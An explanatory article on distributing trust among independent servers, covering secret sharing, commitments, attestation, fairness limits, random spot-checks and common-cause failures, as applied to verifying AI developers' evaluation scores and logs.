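# Splitting trust among independent servers to verify AI computation, evaluations and logs

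## What it means to split trust among servers

Splitting trust among servers means building a computer system so that no single organisation can defeat its security. Several organisations each run a server, and the system keeps a secret, or exposes a false result, as long as enough servers follow the rules. In some designs, one is enough. Cryptographers developed the idea for anonymous mail and private database searches, long before anyone needed to check claims about AI models.

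For example, a developer might put 100 dangerous requests to a new model, find that it complies with 7 of them, and publish that figure. The model, requests, answers and grades are all stored on the developer's machines. An outsider can't tell whether an employee changed a 12 to a 7, whether the developer tested the model it sells, or whether it ran the test five times and published only the best result.

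Yann LeCun told the Financial Times, as he left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the published results for Meta's Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Outsiders can seldom catch such swaps by comparing reports, because most results have only one source. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark had results from only one party. That party is usually an outside tester and not the developer, so the figure reflects a lack of second reports more than the extent of self-reporting. For the 180 pairings with reports from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' reports gave none of the basic settings needed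 for a re-run, and the outsiders' reports gave 16.6% of them on average.

Three more organisations now take part. A university receives the model and the 100 requests and runs the test again. An auditor takes a copy of the answers on the day of the run and keeps it. A standards body signs and dates a short fingerprint of the results file. A developer that wants to rewrite the file next month must persuade both the auditor and the standards body to cooperate, or break into both their systems. Neither of them would notice a number that was false from the start, but the university might, because it reran the test.

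Two honest runs of the same evaluation can produce different scores. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's own harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with OpenAI's, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Smaller choices also affect scores. The research group Epoch AI got scores from 74% to 80% for one model on one science test by varying the configuration, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. A second organisation's score is a check on the first only if both have fixed the same model, questions, harness and settings beforehand.

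### Operators, trust domains and anytrust

A server's operator is the organisation that controls the server, its keys and its software updates. An honest server follows the agreed protocol and, as *Scalable Anonymous Group Communication in the Anytrust Model* requires, does not save, leak or share anything it is supposed to hide or destroy. Without the second requirement, a server could send every correct message, secretly keep data it should have destroyed, and still count as honest. A corrupt server does whatever its attacker or operator wants. A well-meaning university's server can therefore be corrupt if someone has stolen its password. Corrupt servers collude when they share what they know or coordinate what they report.

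A trust domain is everything that one successful attack or one dishonest operator can control. Security guarantees depend on the number of trust domains, which can be very different from the number of machines. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a developer who backs up users' secret keys by splitting each key among virtual machines at several cloud companies. Because the developer administers all of the machines, a thief with the developer's credentials can recover every user's key, so the machines form a single trust domain against that thief.

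Suppose a system has n trust domains and its guarantee holds with up to f of them corrupt. In an anytrust system, f is n − 1, so the guarantee holds if at least one server is honest, and the user need not know which one. Many systems tolerate fewer corrupt servers, up to a stated threshold. Anytrust requires very little trust if ten careful, unconnected operators run the servers, but if one administrator controls all three servers in a system, the user has to trust that administrator.

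### Privacy, integrity and availability

The claim that a system is "secure if one server is honest" is incomplete because it leaves out which security property holds. Privacy means no operator learns what the system should hide from it. Integrity means nobody can pass off a false result or an altered record as genuine. Availability means the answer or record arrives when someone needs it.

A design that strengthens one of these can easily weaken another. Suppose the developer's 100 requests are secret, and three laboratories each get a full copy to run the test. One honest laboratory is enough to dispute a false score, but one corrupt laboratory is enough to leak the requests, so adding a fourth helps integrity and hurts privacy. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this trade-off in *Attestable Audits*, their design for testing models inside protected hardware. Repeating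 the audit on hardware from several makers lets each reader choose which result to believe, but a single compromised machine can then leak the model and the test data.

Adding servers often makes availability worse, because if the answer needs all of them, any one can block it. *TAPAS* (2026) describes a protocol in which two servers add up users' data. The protocol protects users' privacy even when one server is malicious, but its security definition lets a corrupt server abort the run. In the anytrust system of Wolinsky and colleagues, a leader starts each session. Users depend on the leader only for availability, so a bad leader can stop the group from communicating but can't break anyone's anonymity.

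### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 hexadecimal characters. The value for the text "7" begins with 7902699b, and the value for "8" begins with 2c624232. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 value, so the auditor and the developer can check that they hold the same results file by comparing 64 characters.

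A commitment is a short value, usually a hash, that fixes data now so that its owner can reveal it later and others can check that it hasn't changed. A hash alone may not hide short data. If the developer publishes the hash of "7" and keeps the number secret, anyone can hash every number from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer can join a long random string to the number before hashing, then reveal both at the end. The cryptographer David Chaum described the same solution for guessable encrypted messages in 1981.

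Timestamping services are an everyday use of commitments. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) describe in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* how an inventor sends the service the hash of a design and gets back a signed, dated statement. Years later, the inventor can reveal the design and prove that it existed on that date. But anyone who steals the service's key can backdate statements, so Syta and colleagues propose that many independent parties countersign each one.

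Signing takes a pair of keys: a private one that only the signer holds and a public one that everyone may have. Here is the RSA method with toy numbers. The public key is the pair 55 and 3, and the private key is 27. To sign the number 7, the developer raises 7 to the 27th power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 55, which is 28. A reader cubes 28 to get 21,952, divides by 55, and finds the remainder 7. It matches. If someone has changed the 7 to a 2 and left the signature alone, it doesn't. (Real keys run to hundreds of digits, since anyone can break this one by noticing that 55 is 5 times 11, and in practice people sign a file's hash instead of the file.)

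None of this guarantees that the number is true, because the developer can sign a false 7 as easily as a real one. *Position* (2026), which proposes signed compliance records for AI systems, acknowledges that signatures make later changes detectable and tie a record to its signer, but do not guarantee that the underlying evaluation is correct.

### A Merkle tree of four records

Suppose the developer stores its results as four records, R1 to R4, each covering 25 requests. It wants to commit to all four at once and still be able to show any one of them alone. A Merkle tree does this by hashing the records, then hashing the hashes in pairs until one value, the root, remains. Writing H for the hash function:

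```
              root = H(a, b)
             /              \
      a = H(h1, h2)     b = H(h3, h4)
       /      \           /      \
   h1=H(R1)  h2=H(R2)  h3=H(R3)  h4=H(R4)
```

The developer publishes only the root. Later, to show the auditor that R3 was among the records, it hands over R3 and the hashes h4 and a. These two hashes are the inclusion proof. The auditor hashes R3 to get h3, hashes h3 with h4 to get b, hashes a with b, and compares the result with the published root. If the developer has altered even one character of R3, h3 changes, so b changes, and the result no longer matches the root.

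The auditor does not have to read R1, R2 or R4, and the proof stays small as the tree grows. With a million records, it takes 20 hashes. An operator could still give the auditor one root and the public another. This is called a split view, and the tree alone does not prevent it.

### Splitting a number between two servers

Hashes and signatures protect integrity. Secret sharing protects privacy: it splits a value into pieces that reveal nothing until someone combines enough of them.

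In the additive version for two servers, the developer works with the numbers 0 to 999 and drops any thousands from a sum. To share the number 7, it picks a random number, say 618, and gives that to server A. Server B gets 389, because 618 + 389 = 1,007, which leaves 7. The operator of A can't work out the secret from 618, even with unlimited computing power, because every number from 0 to 999 is still possible, each with a different share for B. B's share alone reveals just as little. If the two operators collude, they can recover the secret by adding their shares.

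Now suppose B becomes corrupt before the shares are combined and submits 384 instead of 389. The sum is 1,002, so the published count is 2 and omits five failures, even though B's operator never learned how many there were. B could also submit nothing, and the count would be lost. Plain additive sharing between two servers therefore protects privacy against one corrupt server, but not integrity or availability. A design that needs those as well must add other protections.

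### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including from the machine's owner, and signs a statement of which code is running. Schnabl and colleagues picture it as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". The signed statement is an attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lays out how one comes about for a language model that scores applications:

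1. The processor hashes what it has loaded: the program, the model's weights, the scoring rubric and prompt, and the security settings. It chains these hashes into a single measurement.
2. It signs the measurement along with the time and a one-off number, which prevents anyone from passing off an old attestation as new. The signing key belongs to the processor, and the manufacturer vouches for it.
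3. An outside verifier compares the measurement with a reference that the agency published beforehand.

If the published reference value begins 7902 but the one in the attestation begins 2c62, the machine has loaded something other than the approved set-up, and the verifier rejects the attestation. For the developer whose result was 7 out of 100, an attestation can tie that result to the hash of a particular model and set of requests. To check that the model hasn't been swapped, a customer can then demand an attestation with the same model hash from the service it pays for.

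A trusted execution environment (TEE) requires the customer to trust the chip. An attestation identifies code but doesn't show that the code is any good, and a hardware flaw can break the isolation completely. Dauterman and colleagues point to a long series of published attacks on SGX, Intel's TEE. Running everything inside one type of TEE makes that type a single point of attack, so they spread the work across trust domains that use hardware from different makers.

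### Where the idea came from

*Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms* (Chaum, 1981) describes a way to hide who writes to whom, even from someone who watches the whole network. An earlier solution required everyone to trust one authority. Chaum instead used a "mix", a computer that takes in a batch of encrypted messages, strips one layer of encryption from each and sends them out in a new order. When messages pass through a chain of mixes run by different authorities, one honest mix is enough to hide the link between sender and recipient, and breaking the system takes "subversion or conspiracy of all of a set of authorities". A single mix can still lose mail, so Chaum added signed receipts that let a sender show which mix dropped a message.

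In *Private Information Retrieval*, first presented in 1995, Chor, Goldreich and colleagues asked how a user can look up a database entry without revealing to the operator which one. They proved that with a single server and perfect secrecy, the user can do essentially no better than download the whole database. With identical copies on two servers, the user can keep the lookup private without downloading everything. Suppose the database is the four bits 1, 0, 1, 1 and the user wants the third. The user picks a random set of positions, perhaps 1 and 4, and sends it to the first server. The second server gets the same set with position 3 added, or removed if it was already there. Each server replies with 1 if its positions hold an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Here the replies are 0 and 1, and because they differ, the third bit is 1. Each operator has received only a random-looking set.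 This simplest scheme saves no communication, because describing a set takes as many bits as the database contains, but their better two-server scheme needs only on the order of the cube root of that number.

If the two operators compare the queries they received, they can immediately identify the wanted position. Chor and colleagues explicitly assume that the servers do not collude, and argue that a server caught cheating would suffer commercially, like a bank caught in fraud. They also advise anyone with more at stake than the server stands to lose not to rely on this assumption. Later work, such as Beimel and Stahl's *Robust Information-Theoretic Private Information Retrieval*, addressed availability by studying what happens when some of the servers crash.

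The word "anytrust" dates from a 2012 workshop paper by Wolinsky and colleagues on anonymous messaging within a group. They took it from anycast, a way of sending a message to any one of several recipients. In *Dissent in Numbers*, a fuller paper from the same year, Wolinsky, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues wrote that anytrust "is not a new idea" and warned that users have no anonymity if every server colludes. Their contribution was to support larger groups. In earlier systems of this type, every member shared a secret with every other member, which limited groups to 40 or 50 people. In theirs, members share secrets only with a small set of servers run by independent providers, and the prototype handled more than 5,000 members.

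## Deciding what must hold and how many servers may fail

A vendor offers to spread the developer's 100 requests over three organisations' servers and calls the arrangement "secure if one server is honest". Nobody can check a design against that phrase. A usable guarantee is longer and less flattering:

> Any two of the three operators learn nothing about the 100 requests, even if they break the protocol and pool what they hold. One corrupt operator can falsify the published count without anyone noticing. If an operator stops answering, no count is published, and the other two announce which one stopped.

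An auditor can ask the designer for the proof of each of these sentences. Together they state the security property, the kind of attacker, how many of the n servers may be corrupt, and what happens when a server goes silent. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) asks for much the same information. In it, the US standards agency invites cryptographers to submit schemes that split secret keys among several parties. Each submission must give separate thresholds for separate security properties and should describe what breaks when an attacker exceeds them.

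The kind of attacker matters as much as the number of attackers. *Secure Multiparty Computation* (Lindell, 2021) surveys how several parties can compute a result without showing each other their inputs. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but searches every message it receives for secrets, while a malicious party may do anything. A proof against semi-honest operators covers a curious employee but not an operator who sends a false share, so it can't support a promise about malicious servers.

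Many proofs also assume that the attacker chooses which servers to corrupt before the protocol starts and never switches to others. A real intruder might read server A's share in March, lose access when the operator reinstalls the machine, and read server B's share in September. With the shares from the earlier example, 618 and 389, the intruder now has the secret 7 without ever controlling two servers at once. Brandão and Peralta call such an intruder a mobile attacker. The usual remedy is to replace the shares regularly with new ones for the same secret, say 118 and 889, and delete the old ones. March's 618 and September's 889 then add up to 1,507, which leaves 507, and the intruder learns nothing about the secret. For a system that will run for years, the guarantee should therefore specify how many servers may be corrupt between replacements.

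### Copies or shares

With replication, every server holds all the data, so adding a server strengthens integrity but weakens privacy. A single corrupt server can expose all the data, however many servers take part.

With additive secret sharing among n servers, the data stays private even if n − 1 of them are corrupt, but a single corrupt server can spoil or block the result.

Adi Shamir's 1979 threshold sharing allows something in between. If any two of three servers should be able to recover a number, the developer can share it using a straight line. The developer works with the numbers 0 to 100 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101. To share the count 7, it starts the line at 7 and adds the same random step, say 40, for each server. Server 1 gets 47, server 2 gets 87, and server 3 gets 127, which leaves 26. Any two servers can together work out the step and follow the line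 back to 7. One server alone can't, because a line through its single point could have started at any number from 0 to 100.

If server 3 crashes, the other two can still recover the count. If its operator submits 30 instead of 26, the three points no longer fit on one line, so everyone can tell that a share is wrong, but not whose, because the three possible pairs of servers give counts of 7, 5 and 100. A fourth server, with the share 66, would show that server 3's share is the wrong one, because the other three points would fit on one line.

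The general version replaces the line with a curve that takes t + 1 points to determine. Any t corrupt servers learn nothing about the secret, and if n − t − 1 servers are silent, the other t + 1 can still recover it. Raising t by one protects the secret against one more corrupt server, but the system can then tolerate one fewer silent server.

### Prio's two thresholds

*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes a system for collecting statistics from many people without collecting anyone's data. Dauterman and colleagues report that Firefox has used it for telemetry, with one server of its own and one run by ISRG, the nonprofit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service.

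The core of Prio is additive sharing plus the fact that servers can add up shares without seeing the secrets. Suppose three developers want to publish their combined number of serious incidents last month, but none wants to reveal its own. Their numbers are 7, 12 and 3, and they drop thousands as before:

| | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|
| First developer (7) | 618 | 389 |
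| Second developer (12) | 250 | 762 |
| Third developer (3) | 901 | 102 |
| Server's total, without thousands | 769 | 253 |

Each server publishes only its total. The two totals add up to 1,022, so the combined count is 22.

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh state that privacy holds if at least one server is honest, even against an attacker who controls all the others and watches the whole network, but that correctness requires every server to be honest. If B's operator publishes 240 instead of 253, the combined count becomes 9, and the protocol does not detect the change.

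Prio builds on plain sharing by adding protection against bad contributors. Each contributor sends a proof, also split into shares, that its hidden number is in the allowed range. The servers check the proof together without seeing the number. This check would reject a car's reported speed of 100,000 km/h, but it wouldn't catch a car that reported 90 km/h when it was driving at 130.

Even if every server is honest, developers can also break the privacy promise by colluding. If the second and third developers share their numbers, they can subtract their 12 and 3 from the published 22 and learn the first developer's 7. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh leave it to the honest servers to ensure, by means outside the protocol, that each total includes enough honest contributors.

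They also considered protecting correctness against corrupt servers but were not convinced that it justified the weaker privacy. For a design to tolerate k faulty servers out of s, the remaining s − k must be able to compute the total by themselves. But then any s − k corrupt servers can do so too, and they can reveal one contributor's submission by computing a "total" over it alone. Privacy can therefore survive at most s − k − 1 corrupt servers. With five servers, a design can protect privacy against four corrupt servers if it tolerates no faulty ones, three if it tolerates one, and two if it tolerates two.

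Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh add that a system with a handful of servers and known administrators may be able to eject a faulty server by ordinary means. That works if the server crashes or returns nonsense. It is less reassuring if the server's operator changes 22 to 19, because nobody would know the server was faulty.

### How many answers must match

If the requests aren't secret, the developer can give every laboratory a copy, and a score is accepted only if at least q of the n servers report it. Corrupt servers need q matching answers to pass off a false score, so integrity holds as long as no more than q − 1 servers are corrupt. A true score needs answers from q honest servers, so the system can still produce one if up to n − q servers fail. The two tolerances always add up to n − 1, the same total as in Prio's trade-off.

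A majority vote among five laboratories sets q at 3. It survives two corrupt laboratories, or two silent ones. Unanimity sets q at 5. Four corrupt laboratories can't get a false score past the fifth, but any one laboratory can block every score, whether through malice or a power cut. (All this assumes that honest servers return identical answers, which takes special care with AI models.)

Some designs avoid this trade-off by not counting votes. They accept a result unless a server disputes it. If one does, a referee decides who is right, usually by checking a small part of the work, so one honest laboratory that reports 12 can defeat four corrupt ones that report 7. These designs preserve integrity with up to n − 1 corrupt servers without giving each of them a veto, but only if the referee is reliable and the honest laboratory objects in time. An attacker who can't corrupt that laboratory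 may be able to knock it offline until the deadline for objections passes.

Under a unanimity rule, one laboratory can use its veto to make the published record misleading, which does more damage than losing an occasional result. Suppose a friend of the developer runs one of the five laboratories, and scores vary a little from run to run. If a run gives 12 failures, the friend can report 11 so that no score is certified, then agree when a later run gives 7. Every certified score would be true, but the record would leave out the worse runs. A system with a unanimity rule should therefore also publish the runs that produced no certified score.

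### Quitting early

Lindell defines fairness to mean that corrupt parties get their output if and only if honest parties get theirs. Fairness would stop an operator from looking at the result and then deciding whether others may have it. Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that no protocol can guarantee fairness for a simple coin toss once half the parties are corrupt.

Suppose a developer and an auditor toss a coin over the network to decide whether tonight's run gets an audit. The developer commits to a secret bit, the auditor sends a bit openly, and the developer then reveals its own. If the bits differ, the auditor audits the run. The developer knows the outcome as soon as the auditor's bit arrives, so if the outcome is an audit, it can claim a crash and never reveal its bit. If the auditor then tosses a coin alone, the developer avoids an audit with probability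 3/4 instead of 1/2.

More rounds of messages help, but only slowly. Cleve's theorem shows that in any two-party protocol with r rounds, if two honest parties always end up with the same bit, one of the parties can shift the other's coin by at least 1/(8r + 2). With ten rounds that is 1/82, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 51.2%. Cleve also describes a protocol whose bias shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds.

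The proof looks at each party's fallback bit, which is what it would output if the other party quit at a given point. The two bits are independent before any messages are sent and agree by the end, so at some point one party must gain information that the other doesn't have yet, and it can exploit that by leaving. Cheating this way needs no clever cryptography, since the party follows the protocol honestly up to a chosen round and then looks at its own fallback bit. If the bit has the value it wants, it plays one more round before quitting, and otherwise it quits at once. Cleve defines 4r + 1 simple cheats, nearly all of this kind, and shows that their average success reaches the bound, so at least one of them must reach it. For more than two servers, Cleve divides them into two halves and treats each half as one party.

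The auditor in the example can simply treat every crash as "audit". This works because everyone knows which outcome the developer wants, whereas Cleve's theorem concerns coins that must stay fair in both directions. The limit also doesn't cover every computation. Dachman-Soled, in *Revisiting Fairness in MPC*, extends earlier work showing that a few specific functions, such as AND and OR, can be computed fairly without an honest majority. Garay, Gelles and colleagues, in *A Little Honesty Goes a Long Way*, change the assumptions by starting with a small group of servers known to be honest and hiding them among the rest, so that an attacker can't target them. Their system can keep its full guarantees even when more than half of all the servers are corrupt.

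Lindell sets out which guarantees are possible for computations in general, depending on how many parties are corrupt. If fewer than a third are corrupt, protocols can provide privacy, correctness, fairness and guaranteed delivery. If at least a third but fewer than half are corrupt, providing all four also requires a broadcast channel, which ensures that everyone receives the same message. If half or more are corrupt, protocols can still provide privacy and correctness, but not fairness or guaranteed delivery.

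The remaining guarantee is called security with abort. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, define it by comparison with an imaginary trusted helper who collects all the inputs and computes the result. The helper gives the corrupt parties their output first, then asks them whether to continue or halt. The honest parties get the correct output if the corrupt parties continue, and nothing if they halt.

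Brandão and Peralta accept security with abort where availability isn't critical. That condition is easy to misjudge for a published safety score, because an operator who can abort after seeing the score can rerun the evaluation and choose which score to publish. The guarantee should therefore specify whether an abort reveals which party caused it, and whether a rerun must use the inputs the parties originally committed to.

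### Cheats with something to lose

The attackers considered so far are not deterred by the risk of being caught. Many real operators have a licence, a contract or a reputation to protect, and early work on private database lookups relied on this informally. Aumann and Lindell formalised the idea by defining a covert adversary. It may cheat in any way, but the protocol ensures that the honest parties detect each attempt with at least a stated probability, the deterrence factor ε.

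In the main example, one party prepares an encrypted version of the computation for the other to run. A dishonest preparer could build in a flaw, so the preparer must send ten versions. The other party picks nine at random, has the preparer open them for inspection, and runs the tenth. A cheating preparer escapes detection only if it tampered with just the version that stays closed. The chance of that is one in ten, so ε is 9/10. With two versions and one inspection, ε is 1/2.

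An attacker who isn't caught may get everything, including the other side's secrets. The guarantee covers only the probability ε of catching a cheater, and whether that is high enough depends on the stakes. An attacker gains on average by cheating when (1 − ε) times the gain exceeds ε times the penalty. At ε = 1/2, the penalty must be at least as large as the gain to deter cheating. At 9/10, a ninth of the gain is enough, while at 1/100 it takes 99 times the gain. A penalty doesn't deter an operator who is about to go bankrupt or who doesn't believe anybody will impose it.

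### How many random checks are enough

Random checking is the cheapest way to get a useful ε. Suppose an operator runs a large batch of jobs and cheats on a fraction p of them. One check, on a job picked at random, lands on an honest job with probability 1 − p. All of m checks do so with probability (1 − p)^m. Therefore

P(detect) = 1 − (1 − p)^m

If the operator cheats on 1% of jobs, 300 checks all miss with probability 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so they catch the operator about 95% of the time. This holds whether the batch has ten thousand jobs or ten million. As a rule of thumb, 95% detection takes 3/p checks, where p is the cheating rate, so a rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

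The formula lets the checker pick the same job twice. A checker who never repeats a job does slightly better. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* (Ateniese et al.) shows this for files on an untrusted server. With a million-block file, checking 460 random blocks catches 1% damage more than 99% of the time. The difference is easier to see in a small batch. The developer that turned 12 failures into 7 altered 5 of its 100 answers. An auditor who regrades 20 different answers has a 68% chance of finding at least one altered answer, where the formula gives 64%. Reaching 95% takes 45 answers, and at that point the auditor may as well regrade all 100.

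Sampling is unlikely to catch rare cheating. If the server corrupts one block in a million, 460 checks have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding it. Ateniese et al. address this by storing the file with enough redundancy that its owner can repair small amounts of damage. An evaluation has no similar protection, since a single altered answer may be the decisive one.

The formula also assumes that the operator commits to every record before anyone chooses which to check. An operator who knows the choice in advance will do those jobs honestly, and no number of checks will catch cheating on the rest. Ateniese et al. therefore draw a fresh random key for each round of checks. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes the same order for AI agreements between rival states. The inspecting side first receives signed hashes of the work run on the other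 side's machines, and later demands a random subset of the records behind them. The inspecting side should draw that subset alone. If the two sides draw it jointly, the operator can quit when the result is unfavourable, which is Cleve's problem again. A job that the operator left out of the commitment can never be drawn, so Cankaya adds separate defences against hidden work.

If a check recognises a bad job only with probability d, the rate of detectable cheating falls from p to p × d. When d is one half, the same 300 checks have a 78% chance of catching cheating on 1% of jobs, and getting back to 95% takes about 600 checks.

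Checks can also raise false alarms. If one honest job in 1,000 fails its check because of a hardware fault, an honest operator has about a 26% chance of at least one false accusation in 300 checks. Cankaya points out that a cheat who can plausibly blame a malfunction has less to fear, but an inspector who treats every mismatch as a violation will soon wreck the agreement. The parties need to measure the ordinary error rate beforehand and agree on what follows a failed check, such as a second, more intrusive check of the same job.

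### Thresholds side by side

The table gives the limits for n servers. "Corrupt" is how many servers can be corrupt while the property still holds. "Silent" is how many can stop answering while the rest still deliver a result. Each figure assumes there are no faults of the other kind. A majority vote among three servers tolerates one corrupt server or one silent one, but with one of each, no two answers match.

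| Property | Construction | Corrupt | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Full copy on every server | 0 | n − 1 |
| Privacy | Additive sharing, as in Prio | n − 1 | 0 |
| Privacy | Shamir sharing, any t + 1 shares suffice | t | n − t − 1 |
| Integrity | Additive sharing, as in Prio | 0 | 0 |
| Integrity | Copies, majority vote (n odd) | (n − 1)/2 | (n − 1)/2 |
| Integrity | Copies, unanimous agreement | n − 1 | 0 |
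| Integrity | Copies, one honest server and a referee | n − 1 | n − 1, if the server left is honest |
| Privacy and integrity, with guaranteed delivery | Multiparty computation with a broadcast channel | Fewer than n/2 | Fewer than n/2 |
| Privacy and integrity, with abort | Multiparty computation without an honest majority | n − 1 | 0 |

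## Finding the failures that all the servers share

Suppose three servers each have a 5% chance of becoming corrupt in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or once in 8,000 years. Adding a 1% chance of a single event that corrupts all three, such as the theft of a password that opens every machine, raises this to about 0.0101, roughly 80 times higher.

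For n servers, the formula is

P(all corrupt) = c + (1 − c)p^n

Here p is the chance that a server becomes corrupt on its own, and c is the chance of a common-cause failure, meaning one event or flaw that corrupts several servers at once (in this formula, all of them). Adding servers shrinks only the second term:

| Servers | All corrupt, if independent | All corrupt, with a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
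| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.012% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 1.001% |

A designer who already has three servers gains almost nothing from a fourth. Halving c would cut the risk to 0.51%.

A common cause multiplies the risk of failure most where the guarantee looks strongest. A majority vote among three servers fails when two are corrupt, and the same 1% chance of a common cause raises that risk only from 0.73% to 1.72%. In Prio, one corrupt server can falsify the total, so the probability that integrity fails is 14.3% without the common cause and 15.1% with it.

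c is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. By the rule of thumb for random checks, showing with 95% confidence that c is below 0.1% a year takes about 3,000 years of operation without a shared failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about software that lives depend on. They argued that experiments can't establish that separately written versions fail independently at the very low failure rates such software needs, and that the other arguments for assuming independence are too weak. Past frequency is an even poorer guide to attacks, because attackers look for weaknesses that all the servers share, and c can jump overnight when somebody publishes a working exploit.

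Safety engineers therefore use a checklist to estimate the shared part indirectly. They express it as a beta factor, the share of one component's failures that have a common cause. In the example, each server fails with probability 5.95%, and one percentage point of that is shared, so beta is about 0.17. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) report in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that the safety standard IEC 61508 gives expected beta factors of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics of deliberately varied design.

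### What servers have in common

A checklist for servers can start with administrator credentials. The quickest test is to ask who can reset the password on each machine. If one person or single sign-on service can do so on two servers, those servers form one trust domain. This overlap can be easy to miss because some companies run servers on behalf of many nominal operators. Dauterman and colleagues cite Blockdaemon, which supplies ready-made servers for shared ledgers. An attacker who breaks into such a provider could control a large fraction of a ledger's servers.

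Servers that run the same source code have the same bugs. An auditor can detect shared code by comparing the programs' hashes. Dauterman and colleagues' design lets users check that every server runs the published code, but it doesn't protect them from a flaw in that code. They say such protection would take different implementations or a formal proof of correctness.

An attacker can take over all the servers faster through updates, since whoever can push new code to every server controls them all. Servers share this weakness if they all automatically install updates signed with the same key. Operators could switch updates off, but Dauterman and colleagues point out that if a company guarding cryptocurrency keys locks itself out of its own machines, it can no longer fix their bugs. As a compromise, each operator can review and install updates itself, on a different day from the others.

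Shared libraries can undo the benefit of separately written programs. Suppose three laboratories each write their own software to test the developer's model, but all import the same grading library, which counts an empty answer as a refusal. If five of the model's 12 failures produced empty answers on the first attempt and harmful ones on a retry, all three laboratories will report 7 failures. Comparing the programs' full lists of dependencies, including the libraries that other libraries use, reveals which ones they share.

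Operators who have never met may rent machines from the same cloud company, whose staff can access all of those machines. Hosting contracts and network addresses usually reveal this, though an operator who rents through a reseller may not know which company runs the machines. Outage records can also help, because two servers that repeatedly go down at the same time probably depend on the same thing.

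Each attestation identifies the chip vendor, because it carries a certificate that leads back to the manufacturer. Few companies make TEEs, so some servers in a large system will have to share a manufacturer, as Dauterman and colleagues acknowledge.

A court or security agency may be able to order every operator in a country to hand over its keys and keep the order secret. A server's location alone doesn't determine which courts have power over it. US authorities, for example, can require American cloud companies to produce data they store abroad. An auditor should therefore list the home countries of each operator, its parent company and its hosting provider.

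Ownership and funding are the last items. A parent company can simply instruct its subsidiaries. A funder that pays most of two operators' budgets can put pressure on both without touching a machine. Company registers and annual accounts show the ties, and a useful question for each operator is whether it would survive losing its largest payer. (Recruiting operators without such ties, and auditing them afterwards, is a job in itself.)

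The number of trust domains depends on the cause of failure. For example, five servers might have five unconnected operators but only two cloud companies and one code base. They form five trust domains against a dishonest operator, two against an intruder at a cloud company, and one against a bug in the code.

### Twenty-seven programs, many of the same mistakes

Programs can fail together even when their programmers share nothing except the task. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested N-version programming, a method that aircraft and railway engineers were already using. Several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Predictions of the method's reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently.

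Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

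Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. At these rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. Programs written in different places also failed together. One from Virginia and one from Irvine did so 325 times, when independence would imply about two.

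Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but gives wrong results with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of the mathematics, not the specification.

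A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose one input in ten is hard, and every program fails on half of the hard inputs, at random, and on none of the easy ones. Each program then fails 5% of the time. Three programs fail together on 10% × 0.5³ = 1.25% of inputs, a hundred times the 0.0125% that independence would give. The programmers share no code, employer or tools, but the same inputs are hard for all their programs. Unlike the risk from a true common cause, this risk halves with each added program.

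Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several former students disputed the experiment for years. They argued that it had used a casual classroom process and too few acceptance tests, and that their own experiment had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence, and that the UCLA group had published no test of independence. They also pointed to a NASA study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one UCLA preferred, which again found that failures were not independent. This replication is more persuasive because one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team that did the analysis.

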